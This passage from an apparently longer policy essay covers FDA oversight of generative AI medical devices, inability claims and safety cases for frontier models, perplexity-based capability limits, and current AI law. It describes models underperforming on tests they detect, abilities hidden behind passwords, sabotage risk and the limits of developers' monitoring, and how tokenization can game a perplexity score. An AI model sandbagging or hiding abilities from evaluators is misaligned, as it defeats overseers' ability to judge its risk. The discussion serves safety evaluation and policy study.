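The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to *GenAI*, an article from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. The American Medical Association called for oversight based on risk. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that groups representing doctors and hospitals want developers to be responsible for safety and performance because developers are best equipped to evaluate their products. This is reasonable for the product's own error rate, but for monitoring to work, hospitals also have to tell developers about failures.

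Lawyers and consultants writing elsewhere made some of the sharpest criticisms of the paper. Lenz expects sample sizes to be a difficulty. The FDA concedes that companies may not be able to base sample sizes for some of these studies on traditional measures of effectiveness, and asks how they should choose them. The best reply is that the number of possible outputs doesn't determine the sample size. A company that defines a failure and a threshold can calculate how many cases it needs, as with the 473 conversations above. Sample size is still a difficulty for rare harms and comparisons with clinicians, because the number of cases needed grows quickly.

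Some legal experts also question the FDA's authority over devices that can do a doctor's job, and foresee confusion among regulators, according to Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns*. The legal definition of a device depends on its intended use, so software intended for diagnosis or treatment can meet it even if a doctor once did the same work. The FDA would therefore be assessing a product even if it issued a "licence", though that word could make the assessment look like an intrusion on the states, which license doctors. Lenz thinks the proposals for testing before sale fit existing processes, while those for monitoring may need new powers. That makes the proposed exchange risky, because the FDA could accept weaker evidence before sale and then find that it can't enforce the monitoring.

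The U.S. Chamber of Commerce objects to the word "competency" because it implies a general ability that a test may not have measured. A doctor who passes an exam has also treated patients under supervision, and people who know a subject well usually have related skills, but a model can score well on exam questions and still do badly on real cases. The FDA's strongest answer is its proposal to test the finished product for its intended use and add clinical confirmation where exam-style tests aren't enough. The Chamber similarly recommends testing specific tasks, such as gathering information or recognising when a patient needs urgent care. Lenz observes that benchmarking and clinical confirmation essentially describe verification and validation, which device makers already do. The disagreement is partly about terminology, though "competent" on a label could still mislead a buyer about what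 the company tested.

Cost is likely to be hardest on small companies, which have to pay for studies before they have any sales. Innolitics warns that requiring evidence before sale can bankrupt a company, and the Chamber fears that a poorly designed system would discourage investment. The strongest reply is that the FDA would match the evidence to the risk, and that shared benchmarks and master files could save each company from starting from scratch. A small company can also reduce the cost by claiming less, since an assistant that only explains readings needs less evidence than one that changes doses. More monitoring after sale would postpone some of the expense until the company has revenue, but the work would continue as long as the product was on sale.

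The FDA has continued to discuss the subject since the comment period closed. At a conference in Boston on 20 October, FDA and British officials described their work on rules better suited to generative AI, according to RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*. On 3 November, Reuter (2026) wrote in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that the agency still planned to develop a policy. Covington thinks formal policy could take several months or years. The FDA published an earlier discussion paper on AI devices in 2019, followed by an action plan in 2021 and the main guidance years later.

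Until then, companies can learn from the FDA's decisions on individual products and ask the agency questions in writing before they apply. Before paying for 654 conversations and the clinicians to read them, the blood pressure assistant's maker could submit its definition of forbidden advice, its three limits and its test method, and ask whether reviewers would accept them.

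## Claims about a general-purpose model

The blood pressure assistant's maker can define a failure because it sells the product for one job. Defining a failure is harder for the company that developed the underlying foundation model, because it may sell the model to hospitals, law firms and students without naming a task for any of them. The company can still make claims that a test could prove false, but most of them are about what the model can't do.

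### Why drug approval is a poor fit

In 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked a US Senate committee for an agency that would license the most capable AI systems, and many others have called for "an FDA for AI". The AI Now Institute, a policy research group, brought together experts on drugs and AI to examine the comparison, and its report *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) draws on their discussions.

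A drug company names a disease and agrees with the FDA on an end point, a measurable result such as longer survival. The FDA then weighs the benefit against the side effects. Severe nausea may be acceptable in a cancer drug but not in a headache pill. A general-purpose model has no specific purpose comparable to treating a disease, so a regulator has no end point to measure and no benefit to weigh against the harm. The AI Now Institute notes that developers rarely make specific claims about how well these models work, and that nobody knows the full range of their uses. It concludes that FDA-style review works best for finished applications.

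Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, raise different objections. They define approval regulation as requiring a company to test its product and letting a regulator decide from the results whether the company may go ahead. This works for drugs partly because a molecule stays the same. A customer can retrain an AI model or connect it to new tools, and it is unclear when the result becomes a new product. Drug regulators also know to look for liver damage and have decades of statistics on it, whereas nobody can assign reliable probabilities to the worst harms from AI. Enforcement is also difficult because US agencies employ over 60,000 bank examiners but have no similar workforce for AI developers.

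Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility of approval. American drug law began in 1906 with powers to act only after a drug was on sale, and review before sale came decades later, as testing methods improved. *Certified Safe* (2024) is more favourable and calls for serious consideration of approval for the most advanced models, once governments have made the necessary preparations.

Opponents also object to the delay. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues that a slow review would hold up countless safe uses of models that often last only 10 to 15 months. A six-month review would take up 40% to 60% of that time.

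### Licensing uses, or testing only for harm

One reply is to license each use separately, since a regulator can test an insulin app or software that summarises job applications, but not "a capable assistant". The AI Now Institute would also require developers to document their base models so that companies building on them can run their own tests.

This leaves out anyone who uses the model directly rather than through a licensed application, such as a person who asks a general chatbot for help with a cyberattack. Some dangers also arise before there is any product to license. Carpenter and Ezell point out that an abandoned drug mostly goes unused, but someone could steal an unreleased model and use it.

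Another reply is to require claims about harm instead of proof of benefit. A regulator can block a dangerous product without measuring its benefits, as the FDA did when it refused to approve thalidomide, a drug for morning sickness that caused severe birth defects. The FDA was then working under a 1938 law that required companies to show that a new drug was safe. Congress did not require proof of effectiveness until 1962.

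The AI Now Institute objects that safety and effectiveness should be assessed together, because every AI system could do some harm and the question is whether the benefits outweigh it. This argument is convincing for ordinary harms. For example, a model that gives wrong legal advice 1% of the time may still help people who can't afford a lawyer. But hardly any benefit would justify selling a model that enables novices to make biological weapons, so the argument is less convincing for catastrophes. Claims about harm alone are therefore appropriate for a short list of extreme dangers.

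### Inability claims

An inability claim states that a model can't do a specific dangerous task, even when testers try hard to make it do so. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, some developers specify in advance which abilities would pose an intolerable risk without enough safeguards.

Developers can present the evidence as a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for its setting. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, describe inability as one of four ways to argue that a model won't cause a catastrophe. The others rely on controls around the model, on its trustworthiness, or on the judgment of credible AI advisers. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) published a template for inability arguments about cyberattacks, *Safety case template for frontier AI*. It has four main steps:

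1. The developer lists risk models, each describing who might attack, how, and what they would damage.
2. Because testers can't attack a real bank, the developer designs proxy tasks, such as breaking into a practice network. Anyone able to carry out the real attack should be able to do these.
3. The developer chooses the test conditions, including the model's tools and whether it works alone or helps a person.
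4. If the model fails the proxy tasks, the developer concludes that it can't do the real ones.

Tests with people need a comparison group. The Frontier Model Forum describes a test in which novices attempt a simulated version of the main steps of a biological attack, some with access to the model and some without. The difference in success rates between the two groups shows how much the model helps.

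The list of risk models may be incomplete. Carpenter and Ezell compare this to the tests that American regulators ran before the 2008 financial crisis, which didn't include a severe enough fall in house prices. But the last step is usually the weakest, because a model may fail a test only because the testers didn't try hard enough.

A claim about ordinary use depends on a model's typical outputs, but a claim that the model cannot do something depends on the best output anyone could get from it. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), Davidson and colleagues reviewed cheap ways to improve a finished model. Most raised test scores as much as a fivefold increase in training computation would, and some as much as a twentyfold increase. Fine-tuning (further training on a small set of examples) typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.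 An attacker who can download a model may therefore get better outputs from it than a tester who only types prompts.

Attackers can also make more attempts than testers. If a model completes a proxy task in 0.3% of attempts, a tester's 100 attempts will probably all fail, but someone who makes 1,000 attempts has about a 95% chance of at least one success. And a model may perform below its ability in a test, for example because it detects the test. Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety research, warned in a call for proposals that capability evaluations were not on track to play the role that governments and companies expected of them.

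A developer can check how well its testers find hidden abilities by hiding one in a model on purpose. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password. Fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations was often enough to recover the ability without the password. If a team can't find an ability that the developer has hidden, its failure to find one in the real model is weak evidence that it has none. Success is only moderately reassuring, since an ability hidden on purpose may be easier to recover than one hidden for other reasons.

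Like a claim about resisting attacks, an inability claim should state the testers' effort as well as the result:

> Version 4 of the model cannot break into a company's network without human help. Five specialist teams each had three months to try, with $1 million of computing and any public tools. Each team could also fine-tune its copy of the model, which did not refuse requests. In 12 practice networks, no attempt got past the fourth of ten stages. Before the test, each team found an ability that the developer had hidden in another copy of the model. The claim expires after six months.

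Reporting the stage at which a model stopped gives buyers and regulators an idea of the safety margin, because one that stopped at the ninth stage might succeed with slightly better tools.

### Claims of low overall risk

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, makes broader claims in its risk reports. In 2025 it argued that the risk of sabotage by two of its models was "very low but not negligible". METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined that argument in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). In February 2026 Anthropic claimed that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion.

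Anthropic's next risk report, from August 2026, covered its models up to mid-July, including an unreleased one. It dealt partly with misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. Anthropic raised its estimate of the catastrophic risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

In *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low. It attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities, and less to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. It had also seen examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, which suggested that the company's monitoring was weaker than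 the public evidence implied.

Limited ability is a reason that weakens with every more capable model, even if Anthropic's safeguards stay as good as they were.

"Low" is also hard to test, because even ten years without a catastrophe would be weak evidence about such a rare event. A developer should therefore break the claim into testable parts. For example, it could claim that its monitors catch at least 95% of the sabotage attempts that an outside team plants in its systems, although real attempts may be harder to catch.

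Outsiders also need access to the evidence. METR could judge the monitoring only because Anthropic showed it confidential examples. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has since proposed that evaluators work inside AI companies with access similar to an employee's, according to *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

### Limits based on perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI's leaders proposed measuring general ability with a single number. A tester gives a language model text it has never seen and records the probability it assigned to each token that really came next. The log-perplexity is the average of

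−ln(probability of the actual next token),

and perplexity is e raised to that average. Suppose the model gave four successive tokens probabilities of 90%, 50%, 80% and 10%. The log-perplexity is about 0.83 and the perplexity is about 2.3, as if the model had been choosing between 2.3 equally likely tokens each time. Lower scores mean better predictions.

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that developers should use this measure to compare models and set shared safety standards. Jakub Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist, and he published the company's own scores, which Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, notes are for predicting unseen computer code. The log-perplexities below come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), and the last column assumes natural logarithms:

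| Model or range | Log-perplexity | Typical probability given to the right token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range in which OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | about 50% |

Eight days later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared limits on how capable AI may become relative to people. Companies would have to show that they had enough safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. The proposal didn't specify the first limit, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI called perplexity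 its "closest approximation of model IQ".

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own scores and offered to work on shared measures. He called the measure an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict text. But he argued that, as the basis for a limit, it misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning.

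Perplexity doesn't measure the effects of reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining and rewards a model for good results, such as working code. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar perplexity scores although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. Nearly all the progress between them came from later training and from teaching models to reason before answering. A limit based on perplexity would have treated the two models as about equally capable.

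Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated this gap for reasoning models with publicly available weights. Among models with the same perplexity, scores on a combined index of abilities rose about half as fast as the best scores overall (95% interval 35% to 75%). If leading companies' models follow the same pattern, which Ivanov considers uncertain, a cap on perplexity could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. The effect might be smaller if companies responded by investing more in reinforcement learning, as Kaplan expects.

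A company could game the measure simply by changing how its software divides text into tokens. Suppose a passage of 1,000 characters makes 250 tokens, and the values of −ln(probability) add up to 190. The log-perplexity is 190/250, or 0.76. If a new vocabulary divides the same passage into 200 longer tokens and the model predicts the whole passage equally well, the score becomes 190/200, or 0.95. The model now looks weaker than GPT-4, although its predictions are no worse. Dividing by characters prevents this, because it gives 0.19 in both cases, but companies would still have to agree on the test text and keep it out of training. They would also have to agree on when to measure, because a company could wait until after the official test to train on useful data.

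### Whether one number is enough

A claim such as "this model's log-perplexity on the agreed text is at least 0.75" is specific, and an outsider with access could show it to be false, but it doesn't describe how the model affects its users. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which scores. A regulator who set a limit of 0.75 therefore couldn't know in advance which dangerous abilities the limit would keep out.

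One number can still be used to trigger further checks, although staying below the limit would not show that a model is safe. When a new model passes an agreed score, its developer could have to repeat the inability tests and show that its monitoring still works. An imperfect measure is acceptable for this purpose if it rarely misses a large increase in ability, and testers can add other measures to catch the increases it misses. Pachocki's proposal appears to allow this, since Kaplan describes its limits as based on loss "and other measurements".

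Several laws already classify models by a single number, the amount of computation used in training. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk above 10^25 operations, and California's law on frontier models applies above 10^26. The AI Now Institute objected in 2024 that such thresholds don't account for how people use a model. They can also miss very capable models as training becomes more efficient. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from a Chinese technology outlet, quotes the Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that most Claude models released in 2026 each took less than 10^26 operations to train. These included models that advanced the frontier. California also counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so some of these models may still exceed its threshold. Others could be among the most capable in the world without legally being frontier models.

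### What current law requires

General-purpose model developers have duties of their own, separate from those for high-risk products:

| Law | Main duties | Must a regulator approve the model before release? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Document the model and summarise its training data; for models with systemic risk, also notify the Commission, test the model, reduce risks and report serious incidents | No |
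| California, SB 53 | Publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers and report critical incidents within 15 days | No |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Register, publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 72 hours | No |
| Illinois, SB 315 (from January 2027) | Similar duties, with annual independent audits from 2028 | No |

The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) describes the three state laws, whose main duties apply only to large developers. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), Illinois was the first state to require independent audits of these developers. An auditor can check whether a developer followed its own framework, but the developer doesn't need the auditor's permission to release a model.

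None of these laws meets Carpenter and Ezell's definition of approval regulation, because none requires a regulator to examine test results and approve a model before release. The EU comes closest, since it requires testing of the riskiest models and lets the Commission later order a developer to restrict or withdraw one. That power is much less useful once a developer has published a model's weights, because the developer can't recall copies others have downloaded.
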